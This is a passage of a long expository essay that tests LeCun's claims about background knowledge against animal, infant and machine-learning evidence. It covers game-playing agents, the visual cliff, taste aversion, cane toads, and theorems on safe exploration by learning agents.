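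In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. A rat can learn to avoid a food after a single such illness. When the lever was returned but no longer produced pellets, these rats pressed it less than the others did. Pressing had never made them ill, so rats acting only out of habit should have continued. They seem to have expected a pellet that they no longer wanted. After much longer training, though, rats do keep pressing, so the same animal can press a lever for an expected result at one time and out of habit at another.

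The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues used with people in 2011, also separates the two. Suppose button A usually leads to a red room and button B usually leads to a blue one, but each occasionally leads to the other room. You press A, end up in the blue room by a fluke, and find money there. If you just repeat whatever was rewarded, you press A again. If you have a model of where the buttons lead, you press B, because B is the more reliable way back to the blue room. People's choices were a mixture of the two. But someone who practises the task long enough could learn "switch after a lucky fluke" as a habit, so the most informative trial is the first one after something has changed.

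### Removing familiar meaning from a video game

Experimenters can't erase what adults know, but they can design a task in which that knowledge doesn't help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a figure must climb ladders, avoid spikes and a monster, collect a key and reach a door. They also made versions that looked different but had the same layout, rewards and shortest route. A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. The players knew the controls but not the goal, and dying sent them back to the start.

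| Version | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that require an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as a monster that looks like a coin | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Confusing empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
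| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players could no longer tell from the pictures what to try, so they had to explore.

The results also show that wrong knowledge can slow learning. Players took longer when objects had misleading meanings (6.1 minutes) than when they had none (4.3). Similarly, the learner in the calculation needs 13 trials instead of 10 when it relies on the wrong rules. In a separate game with a robot, a princess and hidden rewards, 30 people assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

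To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program that earned an extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. The program needed about 4 million actions to finish the ordinary version, and hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space did not significantly change that number. The check is imperfect because clutter can confuse human eyes without affecting a neural network. The researchers also had to use a smaller game because the program couldn't solve the one people played, and they averaged only the runs that succeeded. The misleading version is better evidence that visibility was not the problem, since its objects were easy to see and people still took more than three times as long.

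The program started with random weights, but it had one piece of built-in knowledge. It needed nearly twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture and so treats similar-looking things alike.

The experiment is the clearest evidence for LeCun's claim that knowledge shortens learning, because it changed only how useful the knowledge was. It also shows that this knowledge explains only part of the human advantage over the program. In an earlier pair of small games, 40 people finished the ordinary version in about 3,000 actions, and another 40 took about 6,500 to finish a version with unfamiliar textures. The program took roughly 4 million actions on each. Removing the familiar pictures reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about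 600 times.

Much of the rest may come from knowledge that the new textures did not affect. The players still knew that unsupported things fall and that games have goals. When the researchers turned the larger game on its side or reversed the arrow keys, people took about 3 minutes to finish it instead of 1.8. But people may also have a better method of learning, including a better memory for what they have already tried. Many players of the hardest version said they could finish it only by memorizing it, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the slowest players were the ones who quit, the average of 20 minutes is too low.

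The experiment also can't show where the players' knowledge came from. Dubey and colleagues note that the most useful knowledge was roughly what infants acquire first, since infants have a notion of objects before they can recognize particular ones. That fits the idea that this knowledge begins with early physical experience. However, people learn from other games that pink slime is dangerous, and learn what keys are for by using them and hearing about them.

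### Rehearsing actions in a learned world model

One way for a machine to manage with fewer trials is to practise in its imagination. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, describe EASimulus, an agent that learns Atari video games this way. It repeats a cycle:

1. It plays the real game and records what it saw, what it did and how many points it scored.
2. It trains a world model on the recordings to predict the next picture, the reward and whether the game will end.
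3. Its policy practises on sequences that the world model generates, without touching the real game.
4. It plays the real game with the improved policy, and the new recordings correct the model.

A few seconds of real play can provide starting points for a lot of imagined play. EASimulus also learns to predict which parts of the picture are about to change, so training focuses on a moving ball rather than the background.

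The usual test is Atari 100K, in which an agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. Researchers express the results as

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so that 0 matches random play and 1 matches a person. The human scores come from a professional player. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for all 26 games; in Pong, for example, random play scores −20.7 and the person 14.6. EASimulus scored 20.0, which gives 40.7/35.3, or about 1.15.

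EASimulus beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games. On a scale where 1 is the human level, its average was 1.82, but a few games account for most of that. It scored about eight times the human level in Breakout, 3% of it in the submarine game Seaquest and 0.1% in the detective game Private Eye. The median was 0.77, and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 1.004. Peng and colleagues say this is the first time an agent that learns a world model has passed the human level on that measure. Their comparison leaves out agents that search ahead through a model before every move, which takes more computation. One of those, EfficientZero, had a reported median of about 1.09 in 2021.

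Agents that never rehearse do almost as well. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) modified BBF, an existing model-free agent, so that five copies of its network averaged their estimates of how good each action is. This raised the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. They trained both versions less intensively than BBF's designers recommend, so a higher score may be possible. The gap between 0.96 and 1.004 is small and comes from two separate studies, each with five runs per game, so it cannot show that rehearsal is better.

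However, the label "model-free" is slightly misleading for BBF. Its network learns which actions earn rewards, but it also learns to predict its own later representations of the game. BBF does not plan with these predictions, but learning to make them helps it identify which features of the screen matter. Prediction may therefore speed up learning even when the agent does not use it to plan, which makes it harder to separate LeCun's explanation from the model-free alternatives.

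All these agents start each game with random weights, so their world models are not background knowledge in the sense of knowledge held before the task begins. Their success shows that learning can be made much faster without adding such knowledge. DQN, the program with which DeepMind first matched people at many Atari games in 2015, needed about 38 days of play per game, more than 400 times the two hours that these agents get. Most of that improvement came from making better use of each trial. When a machine needs millions of trials, the cause may therefore be a poor learning method rather than a lack of common sense.

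But the benchmark leaves out the kind of game in which background knowledge helps most. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. The 26 do not include Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with keys, ladders and locked doors that is notoriously hard for learning programs. Dubey and colleagues modelled their own game on it. Skill at one game also tends not to transfer to another. Shanahan and colleagues point out that DQN could not transfer anything it had learned to a similar game, and could fail after a change in background colour that a person would hardly notice.

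### Training across many tasks

A machine can also learn as Harlow's monkeys did, by practising on many related tasks until it picks up new ones quickly, which researchers call meta-learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) applies this to a recurrent neural network, whose activity at each moment depends partly on its earlier activity. The network also receives its own last action and the reward that followed. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over a long series of tasks. Because the correct choice differs from task to task, no fixed choice brings much reward, and the weights that bring the most reward are those that let the network use its recent results to choose what to do.

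One experiment adapted Harlow's problems to a simulated three-dimensional room, where the network saw two photographs and had to look at the one that gave a reward. During testing, the researchers set the learning rate to zero so that the weights could not change, and they used photographs from a separate set of 1,000 that had never appeared in training. The network could still find the rewarded photograph after one informative trial. It must have held the result of that trial in its activity, since nothing else in it could change.

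The researchers also gave such a network a version of the two-step task. Its choices resembled those of a learner with a model of where each action leads, although it was trained with a model-free method and had no built-in model. Training with simple rewards over many tasks can therefore produce behaviour that looks model-based. But the network had practised this task many times, so it may have learned the right response to a reward reached by chance without learning anything useful in a different building with different buttons.

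The brain may learn in a similar way. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes experiments on a task in which the better choice keeps changing. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while learning within a session depended on the activity of those cells. The artificial network also learns quickly through its activity, once slow changes in its connections have made this possible.

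This kind of knowledge is only as broad as the tasks that produced it. A network trained only on Harlow's problems relies almost entirely on the rule "the food stays under the same object". If the food begins to alternate between the objects, the network is in the same position as the learner that needs 13 trials, and it may never adapt because its weights no longer change.

### Adapting within a pretrained model's context

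A language model can learn a new task from examples in its context, the text it receives before it answers. Its weights stay the same, as in the meta-learning experiment, but nobody designed a series of practice tasks for it. The web documents it trains on contain lists, translations, tables and exercises, and the model predicts these better if it can recognize a pattern from the first few cases and continue it.

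GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt widely known. One test asked it to recover a word after a punctuation mark or space had been inserted between every pair of letters. It succeeded about 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one, and 67% with a longer list. On another test, which asked it to recover a word spelled backwards, it stayed below 1% however many examples it saw. Both tasks are easy to state, but only the first was close to something the model could already do. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the contrast shows how much the benefit of examples depends on what a model already knows.

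In Bayesian terms, pretraining gives some tasks a large prior weight, and the examples only have to indicate which one is meant. Sewon Min and colleagues found evidence for this in 2022 when they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, and the models did almost as well as before on many classification tasks. Those models must have been using the examples mainly to recognize the kind of task. Other researchers later found that larger models could follow examples whose answers were deliberately reversed, so models can also learn from examples that contradict what they learned in pretraining.

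Video games are a harder test, because the model has to act and discover the rules for itself. In *AI GameStore* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 played 100 games, and the best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score. The models made some progress in about two-thirds of the games, usually reaching 10% to 30% of the human level. They took much longer than people to decide on each move, and they did worst in games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world works.

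The 8.5% average looks worse than it is because the study uses a geometric mean and counts a complete failure as 1%. A model that reached 25% of the human level in two-thirds of the games and failed completely in the rest would average 25^(2/3), or about 8.5%. These models also date from 2025, and scores on ARC-AGI-3, another test built on unfamiliar games, rose steeply during 2026.

*AtariBench* (2026) compared pretrained models that take in pictures and text with reinforcement learning agents on 16 Atari games, over 30 seconds of play. The reinforcement learning agents came first in 14. Each had trained on its particular game, while the pretrained models are general-purpose systems, so the comparison measures how well they play rather than how fast they learn. It suggests that broad knowledge of the world, probably including written descriptions of these games, is no substitute for practice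 when success depends on timing.

### The teenager's 20 hours

LeCun's best-known evidence that background knowledge makes learning fast is that people can learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice. According to Meta AI, the leading self-driving systems of 2022 had trained on millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drove less reliably than people.

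The teenager's 20 hours of driving and the machine's million trials are measured in different units, so the gap between them depends on what counts as a trial. In the Atari tests, two hours of play amount to 100,000 actions, and at that rate 20 hours of driving would be a million actions. If a trial is a single action, the teenager needs about as many as the machine. If a trial is a ten-minute drive, a million of them would take 19 years of continuous driving, far more than the teenager's 20 hours.

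Twenty hours is also a low figure. Britain's driving-test agency says that learners take about 45 hours of lessons on average, along with 22 hours of private practice. Passing the test doesn't make someone a good driver, either, as new teenage drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. But developers of autonomous cars have to meet a much higher standard than a driving test before they can remove the human driver. By 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, was reporting far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Its cars needed vastly more driving than any teenager to reach that level, so people still learn to drive faster, even where autonomous cars are no longer less reliable.

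A larger omission is the teenager's experience before his first lesson. A 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as long as his 20 hours at the wheel. In that time he has crossed roads, ridden a bicycle, sat in the passenger seat and perhaps played racing games. He also inherited a visual system, and much of what it needs to recognize moving objects was in place before he opened his eyes. The machine uses many of its labelled images to learn what a pedestrian looks like, which the teenager has known since he was a toddler, so those images should be compared with his 90,000 waking hours rather than his 20 hours of driving.

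A learner driver also has an instructor. A sentence that picks out one rule from 1,024, such as "stop when the light is red", gives him 10 bits of information, as much as ten trials that each rule out half the remaining rules. The instructor also warns him about mistakes before he makes them and can often brake to prevent them, so he can learn by trial and error without the worst errors. Engineers also designed the signs, lanes and controls for people with his eyes, hands and expectations. A program that learns only from a numerical reward gets none of this help.

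LeCun himself claims that the teenager draws on 17 years of experience, so pointing this out is no objection to him. But because of that experience, the comparison isn't evidence that people have a better learning method. It also doesn't show which part of the experience matters, or that the teenager predicts anything. Years of cycling may have given him habits of looking and steering that work in a car with small adjustments, much as the monkeys' expectations about old objects worked for new ones. Slowing down on his first snowy road would be better evidence of a world model than passing his test quickly.

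Even so, almost none of those 90,000 hours were driving practice, and the teenager can still use what he learned in them to drive. The systems LeCun had in mind collected most of their data for the one task they had to perform. V-JEPA 2-AC is closer to the teenager's case because it learned mostly from general video before it controlled a robot arm, although it often failed to grasp things. A fair comparison would give a machine similar general experience and an instructor it could understand, and would start counting only when it began to drive.

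## How animals and people avoid danger they have not met before

Harlow's monkeys could guess safely because a wrong choice lost them only one piece of food, but a monkey that guesses wrongly about a venomous snake may die. LeCun's fourth claim, that background knowledge prevents dangerous errors, matters most for errors like this one, from which the agent or those it harms cannot recover.

An animal can survive its first meeting with a danger in at least four ways. It may predict what would happen, inherit a fear of such things, be wary of anything new, or learn from the behaviour of others. Only prediction needs a world model. The animal keeps away in all four cases, but the mistakes each method produces can help an observer tell them apart. An animal that relies on prediction makes mistakes when its model is wrong. Inherited fear gives no protection from a danger that the animal's ancestors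 never met. A wary animal also refuses harmless things, and an animal that learns from others can pick up their errors.

### The visual cliff

In *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960), an article in *Scientific American*, the psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk introduced the test that Held and Hein later used with their kittens. A checked pattern lay directly under a sheet of glass on the shallow side and about four feet below it on the deep side. A baby sat on a board across the middle while its mother called from each side in turn. All 27 infants who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled onto the deep side.

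Newly hatched chicks and newborn lambs and goat kids also kept off the deep side, though they had hardly had a chance to fall off anything. The human babies were 6 to 14 months old and could already crawl, so they might have learned their caution, and later research suggests that they had. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes how six-month-olds who cannot yet crawl react when an experimenter lowers them towards the glass. Over the shallow side, they stretch out their hands to meet the surface. Over the deep side they don't, so they can evidently see the difference, but they land happily on their bellies. *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants' Avoidance Behaviour* (Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 30–50% of new crawlers in earlier studies avoided the deep side, compared with 60–80%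 of experienced ones.

Anderson and colleagues found little or no relation between a baby's falls and its avoidance of heights. Experience of moving under their own power seems to matter more. In one experiment, researchers gave babies who could not crawl a small motorized cart that they drove by pulling a joystick. Afterwards, these babies' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides of the visual cliff than those of babies who had not had a cart.

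Anderson and colleagues attribute this to balance. When a baby moves, the floor and walls stream past at the edges of its view, and babies that move themselves learn to use this streaming to stay steady. At a brink, the nearest surface is far away, so the streaming almost stops and the baby feels unsteady. In an experiment that was still under way when they wrote, babies with more than six weeks of crawling were more likely to cross the deep side through a corridor with patterned walls than through one with plain white walls. The pattern helped them balance but gave no extra evidence that the floor was solid. A baby that stopped because it predicted a fall should have stopped in both corridors. If the result holds up, babies avoid the drop partly because they feel unsteady, and not just because they foresee a fall.

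### New walkers at a real drop

The glass makes the visual cliff hard to interpret, because a baby who pats it can feel that it is solid. Kretch and Adolph (2012), in *Cliff or Step?*, removed the glass. Babies stood or crouched on a platform next to a second one, which an assistant could set up to 90 cm below the first, while adults beckoned from the far side with toys and snacks. An experimenter walked alongside and caught any baby who fell. The study compared 16 experienced crawlers and 17 new walkers, all 12 months old, with 18 experienced walkers aged 18 months.

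The experienced crawlers went down drops they could manage and refused the others, but the new walkers stepped over the edge. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) reports that 63% of the new walkers walked off the 90-cm drop, which was higher than they were tall, and did so on half of the trials. The experienced walkers would not walk off a risky drop, but many backed down it or sat and slid. They were apparently not afraid of the height, and had chosen a way down that would work.

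This result counts against the idea that infants have one general store of knowledge that protects them in every situation. The new walkers already had experience with edges from crawling. A similar group in Karasik and colleagues' study had crawled for about three and a half months before the test. If babies learn while crawling that bodies fall when nothing holds them up, that knowledge should still apply when they stand. Infants of 4½ months already look longer at a box that hangs in midair, as an earlier section described, yet many walk off a ledge seven months later. Adolph (2000) had also found, with other skills, that what infants learned about drop-offs in one posture did not carry over to the next. She and Kretch conclude that infants learn what their own bodies can do in a particular posture, rather than a general lesson about heights.

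Infants may not take the harm into account either. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, toddlers crossing narrow bridges were no more cautious above a 71-cm drop than above a 17-cm one. They judged how likely they were to fall, but apparently not how much it would hurt. LeCun's design also separates these two judgements.

### Replies in defence of general knowledge

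A defender of LeCun could say that the baby's world model cannot yet predict the results of walking, because walking is a new action. The baby may know that unsupported things fall, but not which steps will leave it unsupported. This explanation is reasonable for a drop of 8 cm, where the result depends on the strength of the baby's legs, but less convincing for a drop deeper than the baby is tall. And if the model needs months of retraining whenever the body moves in a new way, it provides little of the protection that LeCun wants to explain in unfamiliar situations.

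Another possible reply is that babies have the knowledge but do not yet use it when they walk. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) showed 32 infants aged 13 months a cartoon character that jumped over trenches to reach its goals. It would cross a medium trench for one goal but only a shallow one for the other. All the jumps were identical and none failed, so only the depth of the trench showed how much the character was risking. When it could then reach either goal without crossing a trench, the infants looked longer if it chose the goal for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds against 21.5). They seem to have inferred that it would prefer the goal for which it had risked more. Infants aged 10 months did not show this pattern consistently. One-year-olds may therefore understand, when they watch someone else, that a deep fall is worse than a shallow one, even though new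 walkers of about the same age step off ledges themselves.

The new walkers' recklessness may have come from the way they were tested. In a 2005 study on the visual cliff, 90% of new walkers avoided the deep side, compared with 65% of experienced crawlers. Burnay and colleagues then tested 102 infants at a real drop of 75 cm and at a tub of water. They used a harness instead of an adult standing by to catch the baby, and gave each infant only one trial at each edge. Among the 44 walkers, those who had crawled for longer were more likely to avoid the edge, but time spent walking made no difference. The group's follow-up, *Experienced crawlers avoid real and water drop-offs, even when they are walking* (2021), tested 25 infants as crawlers, again as new walkers and again as experienced walkers. The infants avoided both edges as crawlers, and their behaviour did not change when they began to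 walk.

A single trial is a better test of a first encounter, because a real cliff allows only one. Kretch and Adolph's babies faced the edge many times, and someone caught them whenever they fell. Adolph's group replies that babies become more cautious over repeated trials, and that experienced crawlers still refused the big drops even though adults caught them too. The 2005 study also counted a baby as crossing only when all four limbs were on the glass, so a baby who would have fallen over a real edge could be recorded as careful. With 25 infants, the follow-up could have missed a moderate change. Whether caution carries over from crawling to walking is therefore unsettled. But the two groups agree that caution comes with weeks or months of moving about, which is some evidence against a theory in which babies learn mostly by watching.

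### Inherited fears and inherited suspicions

The newborn lambs and kids had no such experience, so their caution must have been largely inherited. When Gibson and Walk put them on the deep side, they froze with their front legs rigid, although *How we know what babies know* notes that the same animals peered calmly over the edge when they were free to choose. The glass would have held them, so the fear was a mistake, but one that does little harm, and a lamb that makes it on a real hillside will live. *A neuro-behavioural model of neophobia* argues that inherited fears are generally imprecise because such mistakes do so little harm. A young animal is safer if it is alert to everything long and slithering than to only one venomous species, and experience can narrow the fear later.

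Evolution can also predispose an animal to link certain kinds of causes with certain kinds of harm, leaving it to learn the particular danger. John Garcia and Robert Koelling demonstrated this in 1966. Thirsty rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a flash and a click. Some rats got an electric shock while drinking, and others became ill from X-rays or a salt that causes nausea. Garcia and Koelling then tested the sweet taste separately from the flash and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but drank the "bright, noisy" water, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

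Both groups of rats had met the taste, the light and the sound together, so the pairing alone gave them no reason to blame one rather than another. The rats had a prior, in the sense used for the learner with 1,024 rules, that illness probably comes from something eaten and sudden pain from something seen or heard. Such a prior reduces the number of bad experiences an animal needs before it learns to avoid a danger, often to one. Taste aversion also works when the illness comes hours after the meal, while most other conditioning fails over such a long gap.

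The rat may avoid sweet water without expecting it to cause sickness. *Classical Conditioning* gives a reason to think so in an anecdote from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who ate filet mignon with béarnaise sauce, was sick that night, and could no longer stand the sauce. Even after he learned that the illness was flu, the sauce itself still tasted bad to him, so his aversion did not depend on believing that the sauce would make him sick.

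The rat's prior also causes predictable mistakes. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early experiments in which rats that had survived a poisoned bait refused it from then on, but readily ate the same poison in a different food, because they had linked their illness to the first food and learned nothing about the poison.

### Wariness of new food

Taste aversion protects an animal only after it has survived a first dose of poison. Rats keep that dose small through food neophobia, a reluctance to eat anything unfamiliar. When people first put out poisoned bait in the field, rats rarely ate enough of it to die. A rat that nibbles a new food, feels ill and never touches it again has survived without needing to know what poison is or to tell dangerous food from safe food.

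The cost is the food it leaves behind. Suppose one new food in 50 is deadly. A rat that refuses all of them gives up 49 harmless meals for each death it avoids. In general, refusal pays if

p × (cost of dying) > (1 − p) × (cost of a missed meal)

where p is the chance that the food is deadly. With p = 1/50, refusing is worthwhile as long as death is more than 49 times as bad as a missed meal. That is usually true, but not for a rat that will starve without the next one. Nibbling improves the bargain, because the rat gives up most of one meal and can eat its fill the next time if nothing happens. An animal that could predict which foods were safe would do better still, as it would lose no meals at all.

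Wariness of new food fails when a nibble is enough to kill, or when the harm comes too late for the animal to connect it with the food. Pest controllers now exploit this delay with anticoagulant poisons, which take days to make a rat ill. By then the rat has accepted the bait as ordinary food and eaten several doses.

### Learning from others

An animal can learn to avoid a danger without first being harmed, by watching another animal that already fears it. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* describes an experiment by Susan Mineka and colleagues in which young monkeys without a fear of snakes watched their parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid without being harmed, and their fear extended to other snake-like things and to new places. They learned by observation, as LeCun would expect, but they observed another monkey's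 fear rather than what a snake does.

Michael Cook and Mineka reported in 1990 that monkeys copy some fears more readily than others. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw it panic at the snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw it panic at the flowers did not become afraid of flowers. When the reward was food, monkeys learned equally well from the snake and flower images, so they had no general difficulty noticing or remembering the flowers. Their readiness to learn seems to have been specific to fear of snakes, much as the rats' was specific to linking taste with illness.

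Researchers disagree about how much of this readiness is inherited. *Lesions of either anterior orbitofrontal cortex or ventrolateral prefrontal cortex*, a study of marmosets, cites reports that some captive-bred monkeys, unlike Mineka's, fear snakes at first sight. The evidence in people is mixed too. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* reviews experiments in which people who received electric shocks reacted more strongly to pictures of snakes and spiders than to pictures of flowers and mushrooms. But *Fear Conditioning to Subliminal Fear Relevant and Non Fear Relevant Stimuli* found that when the pictures were too faint for people to notice, fear conditioning worked as well with wallabies as with snakes. In *Fear in Infancy*, LoBue and Adolph (2019) reject the traditional view that snakes, spiders and heights are among the first things infants fear.

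Caution learned by watching others is only as reliable as the individuals being watched. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* reports another of Mineka and Cook's findings, that monkeys that first watched a calm companion with a snake acquired little or no fear of snakes when they later watched a frightened companion. A companion that was calm only because it did not know about the danger would leave them just as unprotected.

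The learner also has to recognize when it needs advice. In an experiment on the visual cliff, 74% of one-year-olds crossed an apparent 30-cm drop when their mothers looked happy, and none crossed when their mothers looked afraid. Karasik and colleagues point out that 11 of the 17 babies with frightened mothers went over the brink before turning back, and would have fallen without the glass. In their own study, mothers could call out and gesture freely. New walkers, who most needed the warnings, still tried to walk off the 90-cm drop on 30% of trials when their mothers told them to stop, compared with 45% when their mothers encouraged them. Experienced walkers made better use of advice. They ignored it at drops that were clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and followed it at drops near the limit of their ability.

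### Cane toads and quolls

Sugar growers brought cane toads to Australia in 1935 to eat beetles. The toads' skin contains a powerful poison, and Australia has no native toads, so its predators had never met anything like them. In *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) report that eating toads has reduced some freshwater crocodile populations by more than 70%.

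Each of the protections above can fail against cane toads. No ancestor had survived toads and passed on a fear of them. A single large toad can kill an animal that eats it, so taste aversion comes too late, and other animals learn very little from a companion's death. Experience may even have made things worse. Toads look like frogs, which are good to eat, so an animal that predicted the outcome from what it knew would have expected a meal.

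*Choose your meals carefully* tested monitor lizards in places that toads had not yet reached. About 40% refused a toad's leg although they readily ate other food, so wariness would have protected some lizards, but most were willing to eat the toad. Where toads had arrived, this willingness soon disappeared and stayed low for at least 80 years.

Conservationists have tried to give predators a first encounter with toads that they can survive. As *Taking the bait* explains, they offer toad flesh or a toad too small to kill, and the nausea teaches the animal to avoid toads. Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine tried this with northern quolls, spotted marsupial predators smaller than a cat. They fed young captive-raised quolls a small dead toad laced with a nausea-inducing drug, then released them with radio collars in an area full of toads, along with untrained quolls. In 2010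 they reported that the trained quolls survived up to five times as long as the untrained ones. That figure is the most favourable comparison rather than the average, but training with a single toad clearly helped the quolls survive.

The same method can work without catching the animals. Ward-Fear and colleagues removed the poison from 2,395 toad carcasses, added a chemical that causes nausea, and set them out in four river gorges. Wild crocodiles quickly learned to leave the carcasses alone but went on eating chicken, so they had learned to avoid toads rather than baits in general. The lesson can fade, however, and some monitor lizards that had learned to refuse toad-meat sausages later ate toads.

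Training an animal to avoid one danger also doesn't protect it from others. When conservationists released quolls trained to avoid toads in Kakadu National Park, dingoes killed many of them. The quolls came from a population that had lived on an island without dingoes or cats, and Chris Jolly and colleagues found in 2018 that it had lost its avoidance of both within 13 generations. Inherited caution can also appear quickly. Ella Kelly and Ben Phillips reported in 2017 that quolls from parts of Queensland where the species had survived the toads tended to avoid eating them, even if they were born in captivity and had never seen a toad. The quolls that ate toads had died, and the survivors' offspring inherited the reluctance. A great many quolls died before the population acquired this caution, which an individual can learn from one bout of nausea.

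### How much of this safety needs a world model

Very little of the animal behaviour described here requires predicting the consequences of actions. A lamb at a cliff, a rat with a new food and a monkey that has seen its mother panic could all stay safe by reacting to what is in front of them. They may still make such predictions, but their safety is poor evidence of it. Animals often avoid dangers that are new to the individual but old to the species, which qualifies LeCun's starting point that they avoid dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Cane toads were new to both, and the predators died in large numbers. People may overrate animals' good sense because they mostly see animals in the surroundings where their caution evolved.

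The best evidence for prediction comes from the experienced toddlers. When a drop was too high to walk down, they found another way to descend instead of just backing away, and Karasik and colleagues note that their mothers never suggested it. When researchers put 18-month-olds in slippery Teflon-soled shoes, the children began to treat even shallow slopes as uncertain and to follow their mothers' advice about them. Their situation is close to that of the driver on his first snowy road, who has the same body and route but less grip. However, the toddlers had months of walking practice and could feel their feet slide, so they may have adjusted a skill rather than worked out the consequences.

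Prediction is most useful when the other protections fail because a danger is new to the species, looks harmless, kills on the first encounter and has left no witnesses whose fear could warn others. People can sometimes avoid even these dangers, because they can reason from a general principle or act on what they are told. Someone who hears that cane toads are poisonous can avoid them at once, without first feeling sick, and can still eat frogs' legs.

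## How an artificial agent could avoid a dangerous mistake it has never made

A machine that learns only by trial and error is worse off than the quolls that ate poisonous cane toads. It has no inherited fears or wariness of new things unless engineers supply them, and it finds out what an action does by taking it. Most theories of reinforcement learning sidestep this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. If some mistakes are irreversible, an agent that explores thoroughly enough will almost certainly come to harm.

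### Why trying everything is fatal

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which one leads to high reward forever and which to low reward forever. No learning method can guarantee a good result, because the agent learns which is which only after its choice has become permanent.

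Few real choices are that stark. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result about agents that meet a standard called asymptotic optimality. In any world whose behaviour a computer program could calculate, such an agent's choices must eventually become as good as the best ones available from its position at the time. Even an agent that has fallen into a pit and can't get out meets this standard, because nothing else it could do there would be better.

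Even this lenient standard requires the agent to keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has pressed an unmarked button nine times and nothing has happened. There is a possible world exactly like the one it has seen so far, except that the tenth press brings the maximum reward forever. The robot can't rule that world out, and it has to meet the standard there too, so it must press again. The same argument applies after the tenth press, and to any other course of action that a program could carry out, in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. If one of these actions has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

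Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it eventually stops having recognizable opportunities to cause its own destruction. A chess program can work well without such opportunities, but an agent in the real world that had no way of harming itself could do very little, since even a pen can be dangerous. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world brings near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could safely stop exploring.

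The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it is an argument against a standard, not against learning. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An agent that weighs probabilities can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time or may never give any. Trying the uncertain action once early on is worthwhile, with an expected value of about 0.59 against 0.5. But an agent that tries it at step 100 and gets nothing should be about 99% sure that it will never give a reward. Another attempt is then not worth the lost reward, so the agent stops exploring and accepts that it may miss something good.

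According to Plaut and colleagues, theorists can get around the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent knowledge in advance, or letting it ask for help. LeCun's proposal relies on knowledge acquired in advance.

### LeCun's cost module

In LeCun's design, the agent tries out dangerous actions in its world model instead of in the world. In slides for a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022) lists the main parts. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, the world model predicts later states, a cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in each, and an actor searches for the best sequence of actions. In simplified form, the actor chooses the actions that minimize

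C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ)

where s₁ to sₙ are the states that the world model predicts and C is the cost of each.

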